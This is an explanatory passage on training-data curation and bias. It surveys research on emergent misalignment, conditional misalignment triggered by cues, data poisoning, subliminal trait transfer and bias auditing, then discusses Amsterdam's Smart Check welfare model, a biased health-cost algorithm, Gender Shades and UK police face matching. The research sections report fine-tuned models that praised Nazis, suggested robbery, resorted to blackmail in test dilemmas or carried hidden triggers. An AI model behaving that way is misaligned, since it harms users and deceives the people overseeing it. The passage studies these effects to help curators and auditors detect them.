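Suppose the registry collects 9,000 letters in standard language and 1,000 in a minority dialect, and a filter removes 6% of the standard letters and 42% of the dialect ones. This leaves 8,460 and 580, so the dialect's share falls from 10% to 6.4%, and the model has fewer examples of how those customers write. The filter has removed less than a tenth of all the letters, which might look harmless in a report. The registry would notice the problem only if it counted the removed letters by dialect or read a sample of them.

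### Narrow bad examples with broad effects

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough for people to read, but reading them may not reveal how the data will change a model. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and co-authors fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with code that contained security flaws. The model then gave dangerous medical advice, stated falsehoods and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that this did not happen when the model was fine-tuned on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes.

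The effect also occurs with training data other than code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on sets of 6,000 wrong answers, each from a single field such as health, law or car maintenance. Every set made the model broadly misaligned. A model trained on bad advice about cars, when asked how to make money quickly, suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers, which a reviewer is more likely to miss, caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

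The researchers found a pattern of internal activity that they associate with a toxic character. Strengthening this pattern increased the misalignment, and weakening it reduced the misalignment. They suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the kind of character who would give it. Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, give another reason the effect spreads. A model can learn to give bad advice in only one field, but general misalignment fits the training examples better and is more stable.

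This should not alarm a registry whose old replies contain a few honest mistakes. Most of these experiments used deliberately bad answers written by another language model. When the OpenAI researchers used text written by people, they saw broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. A set of replies that consistently misled customers would be more worrying.

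### How much bad data is too much

The OpenAI team mixed good and bad answers in datasets of 6,000 examples. Broad misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, and when 75% of the code was insecure. By the team's measure, it was easy to reverse: after further training on about 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of the model's answers were misaligned.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that such remedies can hide the problem. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then tested it on the questions from the original study, both alone and with an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

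| Insecure code in the training data | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, code format |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |

Some misalignment remained in the code format even when only 5% of the training data was insecure code. Further fine-tuning on 10,000 good conversations did not fully remove the misalignment. Insecure code written for educational purposes, which had seemed harmless in the original study, also made GPT-4.1 misaligned when the test questions contained similar cues.

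In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were poisonous fish recipes and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. None of the model's answers to a bored person on a road trip were misaligned, but 8.7% of its answers to a bored person on a fishing trip were.

The registry should therefore test a fine-tuned model on questions that resemble its most doubtful training examples. If the worst old replies were about dissolved companies, for instance, a general safety test could miss their effect on the model.

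The size of the effect varies a good deal. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the effect occurs in many model families, but that its measured rate depends on the dataset, the model and the training settings. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a model that became misaligned soon after training on bad data and recovered soon after a return to good data, and suggests that the effect may be brittle and superficial. I am less sure of the recovery than of the brittleness, because Dubiński and colleagues' results show that a model can appear to have recovered on one set of questions but not on another.

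Some bad training examples do more damage than others. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice. Afterward, about 45% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. They estimated each example's influence with methods like those that trace a prediction to its training examples. Removing a random fifth of the advice barely changed the misalignment rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%.

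Software that scores text for harmfulness predicted these differences less well. In a half-and-half mixture of good and bad advice, it separated the two almost perfectly, but it could not fully identify which bad advice mattered most. A ranking computed on one model worked less well for another. More worrying for a curator, a random 5% of the bad advice, about 300 examples, did as much damage on its own as the full set.

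### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Many organizations now use one language model to write training examples for another. Cloud and co-authors (2025) found that the second model can pick up traits of the first that appear nowhere in the examples, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*.

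1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. Software discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. The researchers fine-tune a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

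A person checking the lists for mentions of cats would find none. The effect also occurs with ordinary prose. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the student learned from a teacher's faithful paraphrases of other texts. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the texts were unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 points when they contradicted the preference.

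Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It appeared with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that reduces compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. The effect was strongest when the added set was intermediate in size, and it disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters. It also depended on the model's standing instructions. In one case, the student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it received the same instructions as during training, but in only 12.9% when it received none. The original model's rate was 8.9%.

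The teacher and student may also need to be closely related. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that three animal preferences did not transfer between two model families. But the evidence is mixed. *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which traits did pass between different models, and one in which a trait passed even though the researchers trained all the student's parameters.

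The fragility of this transfer is only partly reassuring, because LoRA is popular and organizations often use the same standing instructions in training and in deployment. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a possible defence, a method that identifies and blocks such transfers without making the student worse at its task. Until such methods are routine, an organization can record in the registry which model wrote each synthetic example and test that model for unwanted traits, as *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* recommends.

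### Examples that include the reasons

A few examples can change a model's behaviour far beyond their subject, so well-chosen ones might improve it broadly. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic looked for such examples. They started with the blackmail scenario and similar fictional dilemmas, in which earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved very badly.

*Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, on the website Clauday, reports that training a model on good responses to ethical dilemmas that the model itself faces lowered its rate of blackmail from 22% to 15%. When the responses also included the ethical reasoning behind them, the rate fell to 3%. A different dataset, in which the model advises people who face ethical dilemmas of their own, achieved similar gains with 3 million tokens to those from 85 million tokens of examples resembling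 the test.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that training directly on cases like the test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. The advice dataset's success is therefore more convincing, because its examples look so unlike the test. This suggests that the registry should choose old replies that explain why a rule applies over replies that only state the outcome. However, this extrapolates from ethical dilemmas to company law, so the registry would have to try it.

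### Forecasting behaviour from a dataset

Biderman and colleagues argued that nobody can yet predict a model's behaviour from the design of its dataset. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, have made some progress on the narrower problem of predicting whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will noticeably increase a given fault, such as flattery or deception.

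To score the forecasts against actual results, the researchers fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and tested them for 16 faults, with 200 multiple-choice questions per fault. They counted a fault as having emerged if the rate of bad answers rose significantly and by more than harmless fine-tuning typically raises it. The forecaster learned from results for the 12 weaker models, then predicted results for the five strongest on datasets it had not seen.

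It combines four numbers, all available before fine-tuning:

- α, how often this fault emerged in earlier experiments
- γ, how coherently the dataset pushes a model towards this fault
- B, the highest such score that the dataset receives for any fault
- b, how often the model already shows the fault

An AI agent supplies the material for γ and B. It samples roughly 100 to 200 of the dataset's 1,000 examples, searches the rest for suspicious patterns and writes a report, which another model scores for each fault. A standard formula, logistic regression, then turns the four numbers into a probability:

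probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c₀ + c₁α + c₂γ + c₃B + c₄b)))

The researchers fit the constants c₀ to c₄ to the earlier experiments. In practice, the formula's result depends on the dataset almost entirely through B. This is consistent with the finding that bad examples tend to damage a model's behaviour in general.

The table compares the method with others by AUC and Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better.

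| Forecaster | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Four numbers combined by the formula | 0.801 | 0.134 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four numbers | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Open model fine-tuned to forecast | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| Best general model without extra help (Opus 4.6) | 0.653 | not given |
| The target model forecasting its own behaviour | 0.448 | not given |
| Always 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The baseline in the last row is easy to beat. The fault emerged in about 22% of the test cases, so a forecaster that always answered 22% would have a Brier score of 0.22 × 0.78 ≈ 0.17. A score of 0.134 is a real but modest improvement on that. On a test set with equal numbers of both outcomes, the method was right 69.7% of the time.

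The researchers also used the forecasts to clean data. In each round, the forecaster estimates the risk of every fault. A classifier then reads each example together with the forecast and removes examples that show a flagged fault. The rounds stop when no risk exceeds the level of a harmless dataset.

Researchers tested forecast-based filtering on 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset, all of which had passed OpenAI's filter for fine-tuning data. On the multiple-choice questions, this method led to the least added misalignment in all four models, although it tied with an ordinary classifier on one. But removing the same number of examples at random sometimes worked just as well.

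The result was less certain in longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1. Misalignment rose by 0.09 with forecast-based filtering, 0.12 with the ordinary classifier and 0.13 with no filtering, and the margins of error overlapped. An organization could use such a forecast to decide which datasets to examine more closely, but it would still have to test the finished model.

### Finding a bias that passed the screening

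In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and co-authors reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. That November, Clarke and co-authors showed in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that small amounts of harmful data can affect a model even when mixed with clean data. Because screening cannot guarantee a safe dataset, an organization also needs a way to find a bias in the finished model.

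Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, tested how well an auditor can do this when someone else knows the right answer. They fine-tuned an open language model to answer medical questions with one of three biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, recommending more aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing lower doses for Asian patients. For each bias, they used 1,500 examples that showed it and 500 that omitted the relevant characteristic and gave a normal answer.

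The auditor was another language model. It received ten of the biased model's answers, could question that model over 15 turns, and then described the bias it suspected. A third model scored the description from 1 to 5. The researchers audited 163 biased models, three times each.

The auditor was best at finding the racial bias, followed by the gender bias and then the age bias. Much of the difference came from how often the models, when asked to reason step by step, gave the patient's characteristic as a reason for their answer. The auditor scored better on models that did this more often (the correlation was 0.79), and a model that gives a biased answer with an innocent explanation is much harder to catch.

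Tools that read a model's internal activity helped with only some biases. All three that the researchers tried improved the detection of racial bias, but one of them, which pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty, lowered the average score for the age bias by 0.21.

A real auditor would probably find the task harder, because the ten answers at the start all came from cases where the bias was present. But the auditor in the experiment was a fairly small open model, chosen partly to save money, and a stronger model might do better.

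The researchers used a simpler check to confirm that they had planted each bias, comparing the model's answers to medical cases with and without the relevant characteristic. The registry could similarly send its model pairs of letters that differ only in the writer's trade or dialect and compare the replies. This requires no access to the model's internals, but it can only find a bias that someone has thought to test for.

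## A field trial of reweighted data in Amsterdam

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model that selects welfare applications to investigate. An early version wrongly flagged too many migrants, so the city reweighted the training data, tested the model again and used it on live applications in 2023. The fullest account of the results is *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that had earlier examined Rotterdam's welfare model. Privacy law barred the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the newsroom's tests itself and shared only the totals.

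### The model and its training data

Normally, a caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, citing figures from Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city. Smart Check was supposed to take over the caseworker's first screening, reduce the number of investigations and increase the share that were justified. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and hoped to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

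The model used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of recorded addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. Any application that scored above 0.56 received further checks.

The city chose an explainable boosting machine for Smart Check. This type of model adds up separate contributions from the features, so staff can see what raised or lowered a score. Because the model was not opaque, the trial tests the curation of training data but provides little evidence about how to control a model that nobody can follow. It does show that a model can behave in ways its developers don't expect even when they can read it.

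The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. Investigators had labelled more than half of these cases "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. The city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation. The data also had the selective-label problem, because they covered only people someone had already decided to investigate.

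### The first test

In 2022 the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff then reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. In this "pre-pilot", people without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western nationality, and men were 14% more likely than women.

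Lighthouse Reports also gives a detailed breakdown for the original model. The last two rows of the table follow from its figures.

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| Implied base rate | 60% | 47% |
| Implied miss rate | 41% | 56% |

Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the proportion of applicants who had nothing worth investigating. This was 17.68 / 43.88 = 40% for non-Dutch applicants and 13.70 / 25.86 = 53% for Dutch applicants, so the base rates of applicants worth investigating were 60% and 47%. With such different base rates, the error measures were bound to conflict somewhere. The model looks harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the false positive share and the false positive rate, but its flags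 were wrong more often for Dutch applicants, and it missed more of the Dutch cases that deserved investigation.

It is unclear which dataset these figures describe. The ratio of the two false positive shares is 1.29, which matches the 30% gap in the pre-pilot, but base rates of 47% and 60% look more like the training data than ordinary applications. Either way, the figures are better evidence of differences between the groups than of how often the model would be wrong in daily use.

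The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which organizations rarely do before they deploy a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias from the model and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam, had warned that the model could learn historic biases from past investigations. That may have happened, but the model did not simply copy the bias the city measured in its caseworkers.

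### Choosing what to equalise

The city decided to equalise the false positive share, the proportion of each group that the model wrongly flags. An unjustified investigation can be distressing and delay money that people need, so officials wanted the groups to bear this burden equally. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

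The city's own guidance can lead to the same choice. openresearch.amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) includes a decision tree developed at the University of Chicago. The tree leads to false positives divided by group size if an organization cares about errors, trusts its labels, plans a punitive intervention and wants to protect everyone regardless of their actual outcome.

The city has some reason to hesitate to trust its labels, since it admits they are subjective. If an organization does not trust its labels, the tree leads instead to counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person's result would have been the same had they belonged to another group.

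### Reweighting and the retest

The city reweighted its training data by Western and non-Western nationality and did not try to correct any other gap. Among cases labelled worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, it did the reverse, as in Kamiran and Calders's method.

In the retest, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share, and the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants had largely disappeared. Internal tests suggested the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, saw these results as a reason to continue.

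After reweighting, the model still disadvantaged men. Parents caring for children full time already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and the difference grew. The city later told reporters that its bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children. An organization that reweights by one characteristic therefore has to recount the errors for other groups, including groups whose errors it had not planned to correct.

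The gap in false discovery rates also widened. Flags on non-Dutch applicants were already correct more often than flags on Dutch applicants. To reduce the false positive share for non-Dutch applicants, the model had to flag them more selectively, which tends to make the remaining flags correct even more often.

A more accurate model can reduce several kinds of error at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in calling this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed. But reweighting adds no information about applicants, so it was unlikely to produce such a model here.

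### The live pilot

Sources disagree about when the pilot took place. Lighthouse Reports says June to August 2023, while *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, gives April to July. The most likely dates are April to August, which appear both on openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, and in Çapkurt's *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (2025), a legal article that draws on the city's final evaluation.

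Çapkurt reports that the model assessed 1,582 applications and flagged 408 of them, or 26%. Staff reviewed each flagged application with a checklist before deciding whether to pass it to an enforcement specialist. Applicants could opt out of the model, but none did.

According to Lighthouse Reports, the model led to more investigations than the old process instead of fewer, and it was barely better at finding applications that needed investigating. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants.

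The city's evaluation was more favourable. It says on openresearch.amsterdam that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Çapkurt reports that the model selected applications more effectively than the manual process. Çapkurt is vice-chair of the city's personal data commission, which had approved the project.

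The published figures do not settle this disagreement. Because the model screened all incoming applications during the pilot, the city could no longer compare it with the manual process on the same cases, as Lighthouse Reports notes. Any comparison has to use caseworkers' results from another period, when different people were applying. If the city had left a random third of the applications to caseworkers, it could have compared the two methods directly.

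### Could the reversal be chance?

The pilot's 408 flags are a small sample for measuring differences between groups. The counts above allow a rough check of the gap between women and men if we assume that half of the applicants were women and half of the flags were wrong.

That gives 204 wrong flags. A 22% gap would then mean about 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 wrongly flagged men, out of 791 each, or 14.2% and 11.6%. The difference is 2.5 percentage points, and its standard error is

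√(0.142 × 0.858 / 791 + 0.116 × 0.884 / 791) = 1.7 percentage points

The 95% margin of error is about twice that, so the underlying difference could be anywhere from 0.8 points against men to 5.8 points against women. A model that treated the sexes equally would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 13% of the time. The gap would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if more than about three quarters of the flags were wrong.

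The swing between the two tests is somewhat stronger evidence. The model wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women in the pre-pilot, then women 22% more often than men in the pilot. If the pre-pilot's estimate of the gap was about as precise as the pilot's, chance alone would produce a swing that large roughly 8% of the time.

If a quarter of the applicants were not Dutch, the nationality gap would have to reach almost 4 percentage points to exceed the margin of error, as it would if 14% of Dutch applicants and 10% of the others were wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports describes the gap as substantial, so it may have been that large. Several gaps reversed together, which makes pure chance less likely, but the groups overlap, so the reversals are not independent evidence.

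If the assumptions above are right, the model wrongly flagged more women than men, whatever the cause. But the evidence on sex is inconclusive, because the numbers are too small to show whether the model would keep treating women worse or would treat both sexes equally.

The city would have needed about 5,500 applications to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real gap of 22%. De Koning wanted roughly 12 more months of testing. The extra testing would have brought the total close to 5,500 at the pilot's pace, but it would also have required the city to keep using a possibly biased model on real people.

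### Other explanations

The applicants may have changed by the time of the pilot. The last pre-pilot applications were made more than a year before it, and the earlier period included pandemic restrictions, which may have affected who needed welfare and why. If so, weights that balanced the errors among earlier applicants could have unbalanced them in the pilot.

The city may also have relied too heavily on one test. It found the nationality gap in the pre-pilot and then judged its correction by whether the gap disappeared. If it used the same applications both times, part of the gap it corrected may have been due to chance in that sample. The correction could then overshoot on new applications and create a gap in the opposite direction. The registry could reduce this risk by keeping a second set of files untouched until it had settled on the weights.

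The threshold was almost certainly too low. Lighthouse Reports points out that cases worth investigating were far more common in the training data than among real applicants. A model trained on such data gives scores that are too high for the real population. If only the base rate differs, the corrected odds are

real odds = odds from the score × (real base odds / training base odds)

A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 / 0.44 = 1.27. If half of the training cases and 7% of real applications deserve investigation, the real odds are 1.27 × 0.075 / 1 = 0.096, or a probability of about 9%. For a real probability of 56%, the threshold would have to be about 0.94. These numbers are rough, because the 7% counts the people caseworkers flagged, who may not be the people who deserved investigation. But they show how a threshold that looks strict could flag a quarter of all applicants.

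A higher threshold would have cut the number of investigations. As Lighthouse Reports also notes, it might not have removed the bias, because two groups can have equal false positive shares at one threshold and unequal shares at another.

Noisy labels could have affected both the training and the measurements. Suppose the model flags 100 Dutch and 100 non-Dutch applicants, and half of the flags in each group are wrong. If staff are more likely to see a problem in non-Dutch applications and mistakenly confirm 10 of the wrong flags in that group, the records will show 50 wrong flags for Dutch applicants and 40 for non-Dutch applicants. The model would appear biased against Dutch applicants, although the bias was in the staff's checks. Nobody has shown that this happened in Amsterdam, but having two people independently check some applications without seeing the applicants' nationality would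 have helped to find out.

Of these explanations, the low threshold best explains the extra flags. The reversal is harder to attribute, and a small sample and a changed population together seem enough to produce it. The city did not randomly assign applicants to the original and reweighted versions, so the trial does not establish that reweighting caused the reversal. Its results still show that equal error shares in a retest are weak evidence that the shares will be equal in later use.

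The audit has its own weaknesses. When the city reran its analyses for Lighthouse Reports, it could not recreate the original split between training and test data. Some results for the reweighted model also differed from those in the city's bias report by more than rounding could explain, although they supported the same conclusions.

### The dispute over the project

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, announced that he was ending the pilot. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the decision to autumn 2024, but this is probably a mistake, since openresearch.amsterdam also gives November 2023 and reports that the council endorsed the decision in April 2024.

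The city estimated that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte. The total is uncertain because existing teams did much of the work. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, recalled discussing with a colleague whether the money could have paid for more staff to contact residents in person.

The alderman's reason was that the city could not rule out bias with certainty. Çapkurt objects that nobody can ever do that, and that the question is how much bias is acceptable and how to minimise its worst forms. This criticism seems right. The results would have been easier to act on if the city had decided before the pilot how large a gap it would accept and how many applications it needed to measure that gap.

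Others opposed the project from the start. In March 2022, the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their representatives, advised the city to stop. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data was disproportionate. It also objected that using age was discriminatory. The city removed age and some other variables but went ahead with the model.

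Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought reweighting could not solve the problem. Equal treatment of migrants overall can conceal unequal treatment within the group. For example, if the model wrongly flags 10 of 100 migrant men and 18 of 100 migrant women, the overall share is 14%, which could match the share among everyone else. An organization can check these smaller groups separately, but they soon contain too few people for the results to be useful. With 200 migrant women in the pilot, the margin of error on their false positive share would have been almost 5 percentage points.

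De Zwart also objected to using patterns in past data to judge how individuals will behave, an objection that would hold even if the weights were perfect. In November 2023 he advised the city to stop, partly because it had not shown that the model was useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment.

The main reply is that the caseworkers were biased too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, said returning to the manual process was also a decision, since that process has its own biases. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the existing system discriminated and said her group had always maintained this.

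The reply is a good argument against treating the manual process as neutral, but it does not show that the model was better. The model's advantage over caseworkers is disputed, and the city had other options, such as retraining its caseworkers or investigating fewer people.

In March 2025 Bodaar said that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The Algorithm Register now lists Smart Check as out of use, but the entry, last changed in September 2025, still includes the city's earlier statement that the model treated almost all groups more equally than staff did. The city had promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times.

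## Audits of systems already in use

Amsterdam ran reporters' tests for them and shared the totals, but most outsiders get less help. They can often measure how a deployed model treats different groups. To explain a difference, they also need to know what its makers trained it to predict and on which examples, and companies usually keep both secret.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known exception. The researchers had a commercial model's inputs, its scores, the label it predicted and the patients' medical records. US health systems use the model to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year.

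At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified for the programme automatically. The system prompted doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th. Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

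The model did not use race as an input. Its label was the patient's medical costs, which it predicted about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to have costs of $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. Anyone who tested the model against this label would have found little wrong with it.

Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but poverty can still make it hard to reach a doctor or take time off work. The researchers also point to discrimination and distrust of the health system. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

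To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They repeatedly replaced a healthier white patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new models on the hospital's data, using the same inputs and method but different labels. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% for risk.

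| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients, and the model still found many of the expensive cases. None of the new models came close to the simulated 46.5%. One likely reason is that the simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which a model has to predict.

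The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the company and the researchers replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, the excess fell to 7,758, an 84% reduction. They kept the same patients, inputs and training process, so the improvement must have come from the label.

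This is strong evidence that changing the label can repair a commercial model, although the trial used past data and the improved version had not yet reached hospitals. The new label, a count of conditions, may still understate illness among people with poor access to care, because patients who rarely see a doctor have fewer recorded diagnoses.

Doctors' judgement raised the share of Black patients in the programme much less than the new label would have. Of the patients who joined, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those among them with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

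### Why balancing could not have fixed it

The model's makers had chosen the wrong target, patients' costs, and most curation methods do not change the target. Adding more Black patients to the training data would have improved the estimates of their costs, which were already good. Cleaning the data would have corrected nothing, because the hospital had recorded the costs properly.

Reweighting might have made the bias worse. Black patients in the sample cost more on average than white patients ($8,442 against $7,540) because they had more illnesses (1.9 against 1.2). Kamiran and Calders's method would weight the data so that high costs were equally common in both groups. That would tend to lower Black patients' scores, even though their poorer health was a reason to raise them.

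A registry could make the same mistake by using the money it recovered to measure how serious a fraud was. The model would learn to overlook frauds whose proceeds had already left the country, and collecting more examples of each kind of firm would not fix this. Someone has to compare the label with an independent measure of what the organization cares about, as the researchers did with blood tests and diagnoses.

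### Gender Shades and the companies' updates

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial services that classify a face as male or female, from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, without access to their training data. Two existing sets of test photographs showed mostly lighter-skinned people (79.6% and 86.2%), so the researchers assembled a new set of members of parliament, balanced by gender and skin type. The services misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

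The researchers told the companies their results before naming them publicly. All three released new versions within seven months of the audit. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) tested these versions on the same photographs. They also tested systems from two companies that the first audit had not covered. The gap in the table is the highest error rate minus the lowest among four groups (darker- and lighter-skinned women and men).

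| Company | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Megvii | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Amazon | not tested | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | not tested | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5 points |

The error rate for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Accuracy did not fall for lighter-skinned men, for whom the services had already made almost no mistakes. The errors on the neglected group were avoidable, so the companies did not have to choose between fairness and accuracy in this case.

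It is unclear how much better training data contributed to these improvements, although the companies' statements encourage readers to credit it. Microsoft described three changes made together: it expanded and revised its training and test datasets, began collecting new data with attention to skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier itself. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each change contributed. Raji and Buolamwini make the same point about the companies' updates in general, since the companies did not disclose what was in their new datasets.

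The companies may also have tuned their services to this particular test. They did not have the photographs, but the first paper explained how to assemble them. Amazon and Kairos are not a proper control group because they were not tested in 2017, so their rate of improvement cannot be compared with that of the companies Buolamwini and Gebru had named.

An audit's error rate can depend heavily on the scoring rule. When IBM ran its own replica of the audit, it reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, counting only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%.

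To collect more varied faces, IBM built a dataset called Diversity in Faces from photographs on Flickr, but Flickr's users had never agreed to the use of their photographs in face recognition.

### Police searches in Britain

Classifying a face as male or female is a different task from identifying whose face it is, and improvements in one may not improve the other. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 algorithms that check whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

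The most detailed recent test of a system in police use comes from Britain. Police forces there run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software compares a picture, such as a security camera image, with the stored photographs and returns a list of candidates. It can leave out candidates whose similarity scores fall below a threshold.

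The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) searched for 401 volunteers in a database of about 180,000 custody photographs balanced by sex and ethnicity. In 3,914 of the searches, the volunteer was not in the database, so any candidate above the threshold was a false match. The table gives the share of these searches that produced a false match at a threshold of 0.8.

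| Person in the search photograph | Searches with a false match |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |
| All men | 1.5% |
| All women | 3.8% |
| Aged 21 to 29 | 5.2% |
| Aged 42 to 76 | 0.1% |

The figure for Black people as a whole combines figures for women and men that differ by a factor of about 25. The exact size of that difference is uncertain because the test included only 60 Black women, with about ten photographs each, and a few who happened to resemble someone in the database could account for many of the false matches. The photographs were generally clear, unlike much security footage.

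Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed every false match, but the software then found only 91.9% of the people in the database. It found 98% of the Asian volunteers, 91% of the white ones and 87% of the Black ones. With no threshold, the right photograph came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. An organization that buys such software can therefore alter the pattern of errors a great deal without changing the training data, but each setting has its own drawbacks.

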